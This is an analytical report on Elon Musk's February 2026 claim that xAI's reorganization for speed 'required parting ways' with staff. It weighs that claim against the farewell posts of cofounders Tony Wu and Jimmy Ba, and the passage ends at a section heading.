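# Musk's account of the February 2026 xAI departures as a reorganization for speed

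## Background: xAI, the SpaceX merger and the week of 9 February 2026

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk launched in 2023. It makes the Grok chatbot, and since March 2025 it has also owned X, the social network that used to be Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. A week later two of xAI's cofounders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced on X that they were leaving, and both thanked Musk. On 11 February Musk wrote, also on X, that he had reorganized xAI to make it faster, and that doing so had "required parting ways with some people".

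That statement is hard to reconcile with the two farewells, which read like posts by people who had chosen to leave. If Musk's "some people" included Wu and Ba, either he was describing resignations as though he had ordered them, or the two men were presenting dismissals as their own choice. The phrase may instead have covered only less prominent staff, several of whom left around the same time. Musk also claimed that the new structure would let xAI work faster, and the company's later record is relevant to that claim.

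### xAI before the sale

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and kept fairly quiet about it until July. On launch day, Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, described a new website that listed twelve men, including Musk, and the company's mission, to "understand the true nature of the universe". Most of the twelve had worked at Google or DeepMind, its London AI laboratory.

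Wu was one of the former Google employees. Ba, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, was among the best-known names on the list. In 2014 he and Diederik Kingma had published the paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. By the time xAI launched, the paper was the most cited in artificial intelligence, with more than 95,000 citations.

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Ba led research and safety at xAI and Wu led the reasoning team. Over the previous year, the company had lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering. Governments in several regions were scrutinizing it because Grok had flooded X with sexual images of people who had not consented to them. It was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

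### What SpaceX's purchase did

SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which included X, was the second time in under a year that Musk had merged one of his companies into another. In March 2025, xAI had bought X for $33 billion in stock (Fortune, 2026).

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion and was itself valued at $1 trillion, making the combined company worth $1.25 trillion. SpaceX paid in its own shares, so xAI's owners ended up with roughly a fifth of the combined company. Investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, though some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash instead, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. These terms imply a price of about $527 per SpaceX share.

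Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI before the merger on 2 February and continued to run both afterwards. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public offering, treats the merger as a transaction between "entities under common control". If the merger contributed to the departures, it was not because xAI's staff got a new chief executive.

The merger gave xAI employees who held stock a stake in a company that was already planning to go public later in 2026, partly to pay for Musk's plan to put data centers in orbit. Nolan reported that the offering could come as early as June. She added that some sceptics saw the merger as a way to cover xAI's enormous bills for chips, electricity and buildings.

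The June prospectus allows a rough estimate of what xAI shares converted in the merger were later worth. SpaceX proposed to sell about 556 million shares at an expected price of $135, after a five-for-one split. By then, an xAI share from February had become about 0.72 of a SpaceX share, worth close to $97 at that price. That was about 28% more than the $75.46 cash option four months earlier. Nobody could have counted on this gain in February, but the planned offering was already known, and it matters for any explanation of the departures based on money.

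The company was still called xAI in February 2026. It became SpaceXAI in July. In October, after President Trump called for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", Musk said he would rename it again, to SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026; Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026).

### The week, day by day

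All dates below are in US time.

- Monday 2 February: SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI, and the merger took effect the same day. xAI had planned an all-hands, a meeting of the whole staff, for this week, but put it off until the 10th.
- Monday 9 February, at night: Wu posted on X that he was leaving.
- Tuesday 10 February: Ba posted his own farewell, some hours after Wu's.
- Tuesday 10 February, in the evening: Musk held the all-hands. He presented a division of xAI into four groups: Grok and voice; Coding; Imagine, which makes images and video; and Macrohard, a project to build AI agents that do the work of whole companies. He also talked about building AI satellites in a factory on the moon.
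- Wednesday 11 February: Musk posted his statement about the reorganization and released the 45-minute recording of the meeting on X.

The postponement is worth a second look. Business Today's *xAI hits with exit wave* (2026) opens by presenting the all-hands as Musk's response to the loss of two cofounders in under 48 hours. Further down, the same article has the meeting on the calendar for the week before. If that is right, Musk did not call the meeting because of the two posts, though he may well have changed what he meant to say at it. (He may also have known about the departures before the public did.)

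Published accounts disagree about some of these dates, though the differences are mostly harmless. Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI* dates Wu's post to 10 February, and NBC News' *Musk addresses wave of departures from xAI* also puts it on Tuesday. Time zones are almost certainly the cause. A post made at 10 p.m. on Monday in California appears at 1 a.m. on Tuesday in New York and 6 a.m. in London, so it has the next day's date for most of the people who report on it.

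The date of the all-hands is a little harder to establish. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) places it on Wednesday. Fortune (2026) repeated that date the next day, crediting Bloomberg, and The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* cites Reuters for a Wednesday meeting.

The New York Times listened to the meeting and reported that it took place on Tuesday evening. ABS News Service's *Elon Musk Floats Plan for Moon-Based A.I. Satellite Factory* (2026) preserves that report. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions* also gives Tuesday night, though it may be following the Times. Tuesday looks right. The Wednesday date in other reports most likely comes from the recording, which Musk released that day.

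Whichever dating is correct, Musk wrote his statement after Wu and Ba had publicly announced their departures. He knew about their announcements and knew that readers would connect his statement with them.

Besides the two cofounders, Nolan counted at least six other researchers who had announced their exits in the preceding few weeks. The Deep Dive counted at least ten engineers who had announced theirs in the past week, but noted that some of them had left weeks earlier. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and different kinds of staff. By either count, Musk's "some people" could include several people besides the cofounders.

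### Six gone, six left

Six of xAI's twelve cofounders, including Musk, remained after Ba's announcement. News reports in February generally said, correctly, that half of the twelve had left. Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) described a firm left with "half of its 12 co-founders", which could be misread as six people working under Musk. Another version of the Reuters story, *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus* (2026), makes clear that the twelve include Musk, as did xAI's website on the day it launched.

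These are the six who had gone, with the details that Nolan gives:

- Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, left for OpenAI in mid-2024.
- Christian Szegedy, a former Google researcher, left in February 2025.
- Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm.
- Greg Yang, who had come from Microsoft, left in January 2026 for health reasons.
- Tony Wu announced his departure on 9 February 2026.
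- Jimmy Ba announced his on 10 February 2026.

The dates given for Wu and Ba are those of their posts on X. Their jobs may have ended earlier or later.

Nolan writes that five of the six exits fell within the past year and gives Kosic's as an example, but Kosic left in mid-2024, so his can't be one of the five. The five are the others, and even Szegedy's exit only just falls within that year. Still, the exits were clustered, with xAI losing one cofounder in its first year and a half and three in the first six weeks of 2026.

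Based on the launch-day list, which Engadget reproduced, those who stayed were Musk, Zihang Dai, Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen, Toby Pohlen and Guodong Zhang.

Some outlets count eleven cofounders because they leave Musk out. A March article in Fortune (2026), for instance, reported that nine of "the original 11 cofounders not named Musk" had left by then. The choice slightly changes the share of founders xAI had lost after the February departures, which was half (six of twelve) with Musk included and 55% (six of eleven) without him. The company itself counts twelve, but eleven is arguably the fairer base for measuring turnover, since Musk controlled xAI and was unlikely to leave.

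### Dismissal, pressured exit and pull

The distinction between quitting and being fired is too crude for senior departures. Much of the argument about Wu and Ba concerns a middle case, in which a person does resign, but because of something the company did.

A dismissal is an exit that the company decides. For example, a manager might tell an engineer on Thursday that her team will not exist under the new structure and that there is no other job for her. On Monday she might post a cheerful note about her time at the company and say she is excited for what comes next. She may mean every word of it, but she still lost her job because someone else chose to end it.

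A pressured exit is a resignation that follows a loss of duties, a conflict or working conditions that the person will not accept. Suppose a head of research returns from holiday to find that he and half his staff now report to a former colleague. Nobody asks him to leave, and his salary stays the same, but after thinking it over for two weeks he resigns. The decision was his, but he would probably have stayed without the reorganization.

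Pull is an attraction elsewhere, such as a new company, a rival's offer or the freedom that money gives. For example, an engineer has wanted to start a company for years, and she can now afford to because her shares have just become valuable enough that she no longer needs a salary. Her manager offers her a bigger team if she stays, but she doesn't change her mind.

Departures often have more than one cause. The head of research in the second example might also have had an offer from a competitor, and it would be hard even for him to say which mattered more. Still, the company makes the final decision in a dismissal, while someone who resigns, whether under pressure or for something better, makes it themselves.

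A commentator who writes that Musk pushed out a cofounder might mean that Musk fired him, or only that Musk made the job unpleasant enough that he quit. Evidence of long hours or quarrels over deadlines would support the second claim, but it would not show that Musk fired anyone.

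## Musk's account: a growing company reorganized for speed

Musk explained the departures twice in about a day, first to his staff at the all-hands and then in his post on X. The speech contains more of his reasoning than the post, which is short and blunt. The two accounts differ on whether the company made anyone leave, the point that matters most for Wu and Ba.

### The 11 February post

Musk wrote that xAI "was reorganized a few days ago to improve speed of execution". He said that a fast-growing company's structure "must evolve just like any living organism", and that this had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He wished them well and said xAI was "hiring aggressively". In *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization*, Gairola (2026) pointed out that Musk did not say how many people had left or whether any had left voluntarily.

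Counting back from Wednesday, "a few days ago" places the reorganization between the previous Friday and Monday. Wu announced his exit on Monday night and Ba on Tuesday, so by Musk's dating the reorganization probably came first, and both men could have known about it before they posted. That order fits a dismissal or a pressured exit. If Musk drew up the new structure only after they had decided to go, it was partly a way of filling gaps and can hardly have required them to leave.

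Bloomberg Law reported the opposite order, with the restructuring following the two exits, but its report was about Musk's announcement, and he may have made the decision earlier. The all-hands gives his dating some indirect support, because by Tuesday evening, hours after Ba's post, the new groups had speakers ready, and one of them described the choice of a leader for coding as already made. But the first of these speakers also told the staff that the Grok and voice teams "are going to be merged", so part of the reorganization had not yet happened the day before Musk wrote that it had. He had probably settled the plan before the farewells and was still carrying it out.

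"Parting ways" is neutral, since either side can end a job, but "required" presents the departures as a consequence of the company's decision. "Required" covers both dismissals and pressured exits. It doesn't fit departures for outside opportunities very well, because an engineer who leaves to start her own company would have left under the old structure too.

The claim about hiring is the easiest to check, and it holds up. Speaker after speaker at the all-hands ended with a recruiting pitch. A month later Fortune reported that xAI had hired two people, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, from the AI coding company Cursor, and that Musk was going back through rejected applications to look for people xAI should have taken. This makes it unlikely that he was simply cutting costs. (It is also how a company would behave after losing people it had wanted to keep.)

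### What Musk told the staff

*Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026) is an edited recording of the meeting, accompanied by a transcript. The silences are cut out, and the meeting runs just under 39 minutes instead of the original 45. Names in the transcript are unreliable, and the head of coding, Manuel Kroiss, appears as "Mro", "Macro" and "Micro". These errors hardly matter for the remarks on departures, because Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026) quotes most of the same passage from the video that xAI posted.

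Musk told the staff that a few dozen people at a startup can talk among themselves, but a company of several hundred needs more structure. He compared this growth to an embryo that starts as a single cell, develops limbs and a tail, and with luck loses the tail. He said that when a company reorganizes for its new size, some people turn out to be "better suited for the early stages of a company" than for the later ones. He then thanked "the people that have departed" for getting xAI this far, wished them well and moved on to the new structure.

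In the speech, Musk said that people "have departed", which could mean that they quit or that they were fired. He implied that they left because they suited a smaller company, but he didn't say whether they or the company made the decision. The speech alone gives little reason to think that Musk fired anybody, but in his post the next day he said that the reorganization had required the partings.

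The difference may come from the audience. On Tuesday Musk was talking to people who had worked with Wu and Ba until that week, and on Wednesday he was writing for a public that had been reading about an exodus. Or he may have just been shortening the speech for X without thinking carefully about the verb. But he chose to publish the post, which makes the stronger claim.

Musk named neither Wu nor Ba in either passage, and their names appear nowhere else in the transcript of the meeting. The transcript garbles names so badly that a mention could be unrecognizable, but apart from Musk's thanks, nobody talks about a colleague who has left. The speaker for the Grok group even praised xAI's record in reasoning, from Grok 1.5 to Grok 3, without mentioning Wu, who had led the reasoning team until that week. Most people in the room must have thought of the two cofounders when Musk thanked the departed,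 but he did not say whether he also counted them among those whose exit the reorganization had "required."

### The argument from company stages

Musk argues that a company has to change its structure as it grows, and that the new structure does not suit some of the people who built the old one.

The first step is ordinary management and hard to dispute. Thirty people form 435 possible pairs, and everyone can just about know what everyone else is doing. Three hundred people form 44,850 pairs, about a hundred times as many, so somebody has to decide who talks to whom. Musk gave no headcount for xAI, but he said more structure becomes necessary at "several hundred" people.

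The second step is weaker. A company that reorganizes can give people new jobs, so it has to part with them only if it has no suitable job to offer or they refuse the one it offers. Musk's remark about early and late stages is meant to explain why people would still have to leave, and it has some merit. An engineer who does superb work in a team of six may be miserable managing sixty people, or bad at it.

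But this explanation fits Wu and Ba poorly. Three of the four people Musk chose to lead the new groups were also cofounders, so being there from the start did not rule anyone out. *xAI* (Wayt, 2025), an organization chart last updated on 23 November, listed Wu and Guodong Zhang, both of whom Musk had promoted that year, as two of the most important figures at the company. Eleven weeks later, Zhang was about to take charge of a product group and Wu was leaving. xAI can't have moved from an early stage to a later one in that time, unless the merger with SpaceX counts as the change.

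The recruiting pitches at the all-hands also presented xAI as a startup, though Musk had just described it as outgrowing that stage. The Grok speaker promised newcomers that they would face no "organizational overhead" and wouldn't have to write documents before doing things. (Reuters attributes a line from the same pitch, that working at xAI is "a grind", to Musk, but the speaker was probably someone else, since they also describe coming to xAI as the opportunity of a lifetime.) A speaker from the team that builds the training software told recruits that they would not be one of a thousand people working on the same problem. About 15 people had worked on pre-training, the first and largest phase of training a model, for Grok 3, perhaps seven of them on the training system itself.

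Musk may also have reorganized xAI because something had gone wrong. TechCentral.ie describes the restructuring as his response to performance problems, and by mid-March, according to Fortune, Musk was saying that xAI had not been built right. The company could have been both growing fast and working badly, but the two reasons have different implications for the departures. Growth alone would not mean that anyone was at fault, whereas if Musk was repairing a failure, he probably had views about who had caused it, which makes dismissals more likely.

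### Four groups over a shared base

Reuters names the heads of the four groups:

| Group | What it makes | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Grok main and voice | The general Grok model and its speech products | Aman Madaan |
| Coding | Models that write and debug software | Manuel Kroiss |
| Imagine | Images and video | Guodong Zhang |
| Macrohard | Agents that use a computer as a person would | Toby Pohlen |

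Of the four, only Madaan was not a cofounder. The other three had left before SpaceX's public offering in June, according to *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*.

Musk placed what he called the "infrastructure layers" below the four groups, all of which they serve. One team, much of it in London, runs logins and the interface through which outside programmers use Grok. Other teams write the software that trains and runs the models, including the low-level code that executes inside each chip. A team based mainly in Palo Alto keeps the Memphis supercomputer running, while a construction crew in Memphis expands it. Another team recruits experts in fields such as law and medicine to test Grok's answers and produce training data. That team's speaker was a man named Diego, presumably Diego Pasini, whom Wayt's (2026) chart in *SpaceX and xAI* lists as the leader of the AI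 tutors and of Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia.

Nobody presented a reasoning team or a research and safety team, the teams Wu and Ba had led. The reasoning work probably went into the main Grok group, whose speaker claimed it as part of his team's record. It is unclear where the safety work went. Their absence is the strongest support for Musk's account from the meeting. If two senior jobs had no place in the new structure, the reorganization could well have "required" a parting, whether or not he dismissed anyone. But the teams would probably also be missing if Wu and Ba had told Musk beforehand that they were leaving and he had divided up their work.

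### How the new structure could save time

Suppose Grok writes code well but is bad at finding bugs. To fix this, xAI might need new training data, another round of training and a change to the app. In a company organized by function, three different managers control those three things, and each has a queue of other requests. When they disagree, the question goes up to Musk, who also runs SpaceX and Tesla and may not get to it for days. In a company organized by product, the head of coding decides all three alone, perhaps the same afternoon, so the engineers spend less time waiting even though they don't work any faster.

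Kroiss was especially well placed to do this because, Reuters reports, he also took charge of machine learning infrastructure. As head of coding, he would therefore control the software used to train his own models. The speakers called coding one of xAI's highest priorities, and Musk expected results within two to three months.

xAI also had an example of its own. According to the speakers for Imagine, the team had started almost from scratch six months earlier, without any code for diffusion, the usual technique for generating images. Now it was changing the product several times a day and the model every other week, and users were making close to 50 million videos a day. Musk told the staff that xAI would "do the same thing" with coding and with Macrohard. Seen this way, the reorganization spread an arrangement that had already worked to the rest of the company.

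This is the best argument for the new structure, but Imagine grew that fast before February, so the old structure evidently allowed a small, focused team to move quickly. The voice team similarly went from having no model to having a product in six months. xAI may have lacked such a team for coding, but it could have set one up without rearranging everything else, let alone parting with senior people.

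Responsibilities were also less clearly divided than the table suggests. Three of the four heads, including Kroiss, had a second responsibility. Pohlen returned later in the meeting to speak for product infrastructure, which he said had taken up most of his time at xAI. A speaker the transcript calls "Gone", almost certainly Guodong Zhang, said he was working with Kroiss on coding. All four groups also depended on the same supercomputer and the same small infrastructure teams. If Imagine and Coding both wanted the training engineers, Kroiss would have to settle a dispute to which he was a party.

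Frequent reorganizations also slow work, because people need time to learn who now decides what. Wayt's 2025 chart describes Musk's list of direct reports as "often in flux", so the structure was already unsettled before the February change.

Musk argued that speed was important because a technology company's current position matters less than its "velocity and acceleration", and whoever moves fastest will end up leading. It was a natural argument for him to make, since xAI trailed its larger rivals in chatbot traffic. In January, Grok's website had about 3.4% of the traffic to AI chatbots, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT and 21.5% for Google's Gemini, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb that Reuters cites.

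The arithmetic is correct. A laboratory that is six months behind its rival but progresses one and a half times as fast gains half a month every month and catches up after a year. But it has to stay that much faster for the whole year, which is hard while replacing senior staff. Musk also told the meeting that xAI was already moving faster than any other company and that "no one's even close". If he believed that, slowness was a strange reason to part with anyone, though he may have thought that even the fastest company was not yet fast enough.

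### Two precedents: Starlink and the Superchargers

Two earlier cases in which Musk abruptly removed senior people help show what he may have meant in February, and one is about as good a precedent as his defenders could hope for.

In June 2018 Musk flew to the Seattle area to meet the engineers developing Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. Within hours of landing he had fired at least seven of the program's senior managers after disagreements about its pace, two employees told Reuters (*Musk shakes up SpaceX in race to make satellite launch window*, Oman Observer, 2018). He quickly brought in managers from SpaceX's California headquarters to replace some of them. Those fired included Rajeev Badyal, the vice president in charge of satellites. Badyal apparently wanted to launch and test three more rounds of prototypes before mass production, Teslarati reported, while Musk wanted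 simpler satellites sooner. Musk aimed to launch the first batch in mid-2019 (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

SpaceX launched its first 60 production satellites in May 2019, and Starlink has since become by far the largest satellite network in the world. Nobody can know when Badyal's team would have launched or how good its satellites would have been, but Musk met his launch date after removing the people who disagreed with him about speed.

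Asked about the changes in 2018, SpaceX spokesperson Eva Behrend said the company had applied what it learned from its demonstration satellites and reorganized so that it could fly the next design soon, as Reuters reported in *Elon Musk shakes up SpaceX in race for satellite launch* (2018). She had nothing further to add about the reorganization. Employees told Reuters about the firings. So one of Musk's companies had already used a reorganization for speed to publicly explain what employees described as firings, which makes it more plausible that "reorganized" meant the same in 2026. But no evidence has emerged that the managers Musk fired in 2018 had first announced their own departures with warm thanks to him, as Wu and Ba did.

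The second case is much less helpful to Musk. Rebecca Tinucci, who ran Tesla's Supercharger network of electric-car charging stations, had already cut 15% to 20% of her staff when she met Musk in April 2024 to discuss the network's future. He wanted more layoffs. After she objected that deeper cuts would damage the business, he fired her and her entire team of about 500 people, according to former employees interviewed for Reuters' *The inside story of Musk’s mass firings of Tesla Supercharger staff* (2024).

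Musk then announced that Tesla would expand the network at a "slower pace". Ten days later he promised to spend well over $500 million on new chargers that year, but two of Reuters' sources said this was less than Tesla had originally planned, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Former Tesla Supercharger Staffers Reveal Details of Department Fallout, Aftermath*. Meanwhile, a supply manager wrote to contractors asking them to hold off on work, and Quartz reported that Musk was trying to rehire some of the fired staff. The network did keep growing, so the firings were not the catastrophe that some former staff feared. But the dispute was about the size of the cuts, and the slowdown Musk himself announced after them is evidence against the idea that removing people makes a company faster.

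In one respect, an AI laboratory can put speed first more easily than a satellite project like Starlink can. A satellite with a design flaw is very hard to repair in orbit, whereas xAI can withdraw a bad model and replace it the following week. If shipping early and learning from mistakes worked for satellites, it might well work better for software.

The differences in staffing favor Musk less. He could replace the Starlink managers with experienced people from elsewhere in SpaceX, but in February 2026 SpaceX had no comparable group of people who had trained large language models. xAI had to hire them from what Fortune called an extremely limited pool. When perhaps seven people build a training system, losing two takes away much of what the company knows about it. Badyal went on to run Amazon's competing satellite network, which took years to get its first production satellites into orbit,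 but a researcher who leaves xAI can join a rival that already has a better model and be useful there within weeks.

At Starlink, Musk and Badyal disagreed about a specific question, how many prototypes to fly, so it is clear how removing Badyal shortened the schedule, but Musk has never said what Wu or Ba was delaying at xAI.

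## The cofounders' account: what their farewell posts say

Wu and Ba both posted their farewells before Musk published his explanation, so neither was answering it. Both posts are mostly thanks, but only Wu says plainly how his job ended.

### Wu's post

"I resigned from xAI today," Wu wrote, according to the Memphis Flyer, adding that the company and "the family we became" would stay with him forever. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Can’t Stop Bleeding Cofounders* reports that Wu also wrote that he would miss the people, the "warrooms" (where a team shuts itself away to deal with something urgent) and the battles they had fought together, and that he thanked Musk for believing in the mission.

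He wrote only two sentences about his reasons. He said that it was time for his "next chapter" and that in the present era "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains and redefine what's possible".

The word "today" dates Wu's resignation, not just the announcement, to the night of Monday 9 February. By Musk's dating, the new structure was probably already settled at that point. Wu may have told Musk earlier that he meant to go.

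The sentence about small teams is the closest either farewell comes to giving a motive. Orland (2026), in *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*, suggested it could hint at why Wu left, since xAI reportedly had 1,200 employees by March 2025. That must be a broader count than the "several hundred" people Musk mentioned at the all-hands. Someone who believes AI tools now let a handful of people do work that used to take hundreds has a reason to leave a company that large, whether or not it is reorganized.

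Wu's sentence is also the best support in either post for Musk's remark that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. Wu could have agreed with that remark, but he would have been describing his own preference, whereas Musk wrote two days later that the reorganization had "required" people to go. The sentence may also be only optimism about the technology, which is common in farewells from AI companies.

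### Ba's post

Ba wrote that it was his "last day at xAI" and described the company's mission as moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they can use. He sent "enormous thanks" to Musk for bringing the founders together. He said he was proud of the team and would "stay close as a friend" of the team, and he called the people and their camaraderie "the real treasures at this place", according to Business Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI sees co-founder exit, Jimmy Ba bids farewell* (2026).

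Ba then predicted that the right tools would make people a hundred times as productive and that "recursive self improvement loops" would probably "go live" within twelve months. In such a loop, an AI system does research that produces a better AI system, which then does better research. He expected 2026 to be "insane" and probably the most consequential year yet for the human species. Among these predictions he included one sentence about himself, "It's time to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture."

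The joke comes from the way engineers train neural networks. A network has a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss, which is a measure of how wrong its answers are. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the downhill direction and then works out the slopes again:

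new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

A network with a single weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)² has its lowest loss when *w* is 3. If *w* starts at 1, the slope is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 1.4, where the slope is −3.2, and the next moves it to 1.72. The steps shrink as the weight gets closer to 3. Adam, the method Ba published with Kingma, improves on this by averaging recent gradients, so that one odd batch of data doesn't send the weights in the wrong direction, and by choosing a separate step size for each weight.

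Ba was making a pun from his own specialty, though a loose one, since engineers recompute gradients and tune step sizes but don't usually speak of "recalibrating" a gradient. The pun probably works because a gradient is local. It gives the best direction for the next small step but no information about what is farther away. Someone who wants to recalibrate it "on the big picture" wants to pause and reconsider where he is going.

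Ba's pun is weak evidence that he thought xAI's direction needed correcting as well as his own. His words don't rule that out, but people with no complaint about their employer also reconsider their careers.

The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) treats Ba's forecast of self-improving AI as a promising prospect at xAI that he was leaving behind. But Ba wrote that "we" are heading for an age of such AI, which sounds like a prediction about the whole field. If he believed it, he had reason to think hard about where to spend the next year, and he could as easily have chosen a rival laboratory, a university or time off. Ba had led safety as well as research at xAI, yet he presented the forecast with excitement and gave no warning.

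### What the two men left open

Reuters reported that Wu and Ba "have resigned", and that they had said so in their posts. That is right about Wu, but Ba never used the word. Ba could naturally have written "Last day at xAI" whether he gave notice in January, agreed on a date with Musk, or was told by Musk on Friday to leave by Tuesday. Reports that Ba resigned may well be correct, but his post is not evidence for them.

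The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI company has lost half its founders* (2026) says that neither man explained his departure and that both thanked Musk. That seems fair, since "next chapter" and "recalibrate my gradient" announce a change more than they explain it.

Neither man mentioned a reorganization, a dismissal or a grievance. Their silence about the reorganization may not mean much, because Musk didn't present the new structure to the staff until Tuesday evening or to the public until Wednesday. A cofounder who blamed the reorganization in a post on Monday night would have been leaking company news.

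Wu and Ba also left out the merger with SpaceX, which had become public a week earlier and was the biggest thing to happen to xAI in months. They didn't mention the scandal over Grok's sexual images or where they would work next, either. The most likely explanation is that neither man was trying to give a full account of why he left.

### Why four cofounders had left earlier

Four other cofounders had gone before February, and what is public about their reasons varies a good deal.

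Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI. Mathews (2024), in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*, used his LinkedIn profile to date his exit to April 2024. She broke the news at the end of June, which is probably why later accounts say "mid-2024". xAI had featured Kosic in the slides it showed to investors that spring, and he left about a month before it announced that it had raised $6 billion. Neither he nor xAI answered her request for comment, so his reason for leaving isn't clear.

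Sources disagree about when Christian Szegedy left. Some say 2024, while Developments Today's *Another Monday Night Exit* and Fortune give February 2025. The later date is more likely, because Mathews found at the end of June 2024 that all of xAI's original employees except Kosic still appeared to be there, so a 2024 exit would have to fall in the second half of the year. News reports on the February 2026 departures generally listed Szegedy among those who had left without giving a reason.

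Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 for a project of his own, which Fortune describes as a venture capital firm and The Decoder as an AI safety fund. It is probably a firm that invests in safety work. The Decoder also notes that he left after several controversies over Grok, including its far-right statements. The timing doesn't show that the controversies made him leave, but since he left to fund AI safety, he may have wanted more of it at xAI. On the public facts, he is the clearest case among the four of a cofounder drawn away by a new project.

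Greg Yang left because he was ill. The Chinese technology site DoNews reported on 21 January 2026 that he had Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that can cause lasting fatigue, and would stay on as an informal adviser. Yang said that intense work had brought out the symptoms. Of the four, he came closest to linking his departure to conditions at xAI.

The February reorganization can't explain any of these exits, because all four men left before it. Yang left only three weeks before the all-hands, when Musk may already have been planning the changes, but his illness is enough to explain his exit. Cofounders had been leaving xAI for their own reasons for almost two years, which makes it easier to believe that Wu and Ba did too.

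The timing of their exits is harder to reconcile with that. Three cofounders left in the twelve months to January 2026, using the later date for Szegedy. If cofounders left independently at that rate, the chance of another leaving within a day after Wu would be less than 1%, so Wu's and Ba's exits were almost certainly connected.

Ba and Wu may have left for reasons other than the reorganization. The merger had just gone through, and the two men also had a connection that most reports on their exits missed. Ba was Wu's doctoral adviser at the University of Toronto, where Wu finished his PhD in 2021, according to Free Press Journal's *xAI Co-Founder Tony Yuhuai Wu Reportedly Buys ₹670 Crore California Mansion* (2026). They had known each other for years before xAI existed. They probably discussed leaving, and one man's decision could easily have prompted the other's.

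### How far to trust a farewell post

The posts have a major advantage over nearly all other sources because Wu and Ba wrote them and knew what had happened. Most of the reporting relies on people who are guessing or who won't give their names.

But both men had good reasons to be pleasant whatever had happened. AI research is a small field, and future employers, investors and recruits would read what they wrote. As cofounders they almost certainly held stock, by then in SpaceX, and a public quarrel with Musk before the offering could only have hurt the price. They may also have signed agreements not to criticize the company, which employers often ask for in exchange for severance pay. Whether either man did is not public. (They were also posting on X, which belonged to the company they were leaving.)

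So the warmth of the posts is weak evidence that the cofounders left happily. Suppose that nine in ten people who leave a company happily write a warm farewell, and that seven in ten of those it dismisses do too, if they post at all. These numbers are invented, but they don't seem far-fetched. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely before reading a warm farewell should then raise the chance of a happy exit only from 50% to 9 in 16, or about 56%.

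Wu thanked Musk for his support, but he would probably have done so whatever his reason for leaving. The Decoder therefore relies too heavily on his tone when it concludes that his exit probably had nothing to do with the controversies over Grok, though it may be right.

Wu's "I resigned" is much better evidence, because it is a factual claim that Musk and many of Wu's colleagues could have contradicted. A dismissed man who wanted to save face could avoid that risk by writing only that it was his last day, which is true however the job ended. Wu's statement is therefore strong evidence against a simple dismissal, but much weaker evidence against a pressured exit, since companies sometimes let a senior person resign when they would otherwise fire him.

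Ba's wording is common among people who quit jobs they liked, but a dismissed man could also honestly have used it. His post is therefore very weak evidence of who ended his employment, and reports about changes to his duties matter more for him than for Wu.

### After xAI

Wu and Ba could settle some of this by saying more, but since their farewell posts, neither appears to have publicly explained why he left or responded to Musk's phrase about "parting ways".

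Most of the available information on Wu concerns a house. In August 2026 Free Press Journal, following the South China Morning Post, wrote that he had reportedly paid about $70 million for a 12-acre estate in Hillsborough, California, with a nine-hole golf course and a 150-seat outdoor theater. Wu has not confirmed it. If the report is right, he did not need a salary by the summer, which fits the idea that money gave him the freedom to leave, and he also had a lot to lose from a dispute over his shares. But a purchase in August is poor evidence of what he was thinking in February.

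The same article covers Wu's career from his mathematics degree in New Brunswick onward and names no new job or company. A profile like that would normally mention one, so Wu had probably not announced a team of his own six months after writing about small teams that move mountains. He could still have been working on something in private. It is even less clear what Ba has done since February.

Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss, three of the cofounders who stayed after the February reorganization, launched Epochal in November 2026 to teach AI to predict the future (Constantin, 2026, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*). Its first tool, Time Portal, lets AI agents browse the web as it was on a past date, presumably so they can practice forecasting without being able to look up what happened. Zhang and Kroiss were two of the four people Musk had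 put in charge of xAI's new product groups nine months earlier.

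## How the press and commentators read Musk's statement

Musk's post of 11 February had one sentence about people leaving, and news outlets quickly interpreted it in different ways. Some reported layoffs. Others thought Musk was claiming to have pushed people out, and at least one suspected he was saying so to save face. Several pointed out that he hadn't said enough to show what had happened.

### From "parting ways" to "layoffs"

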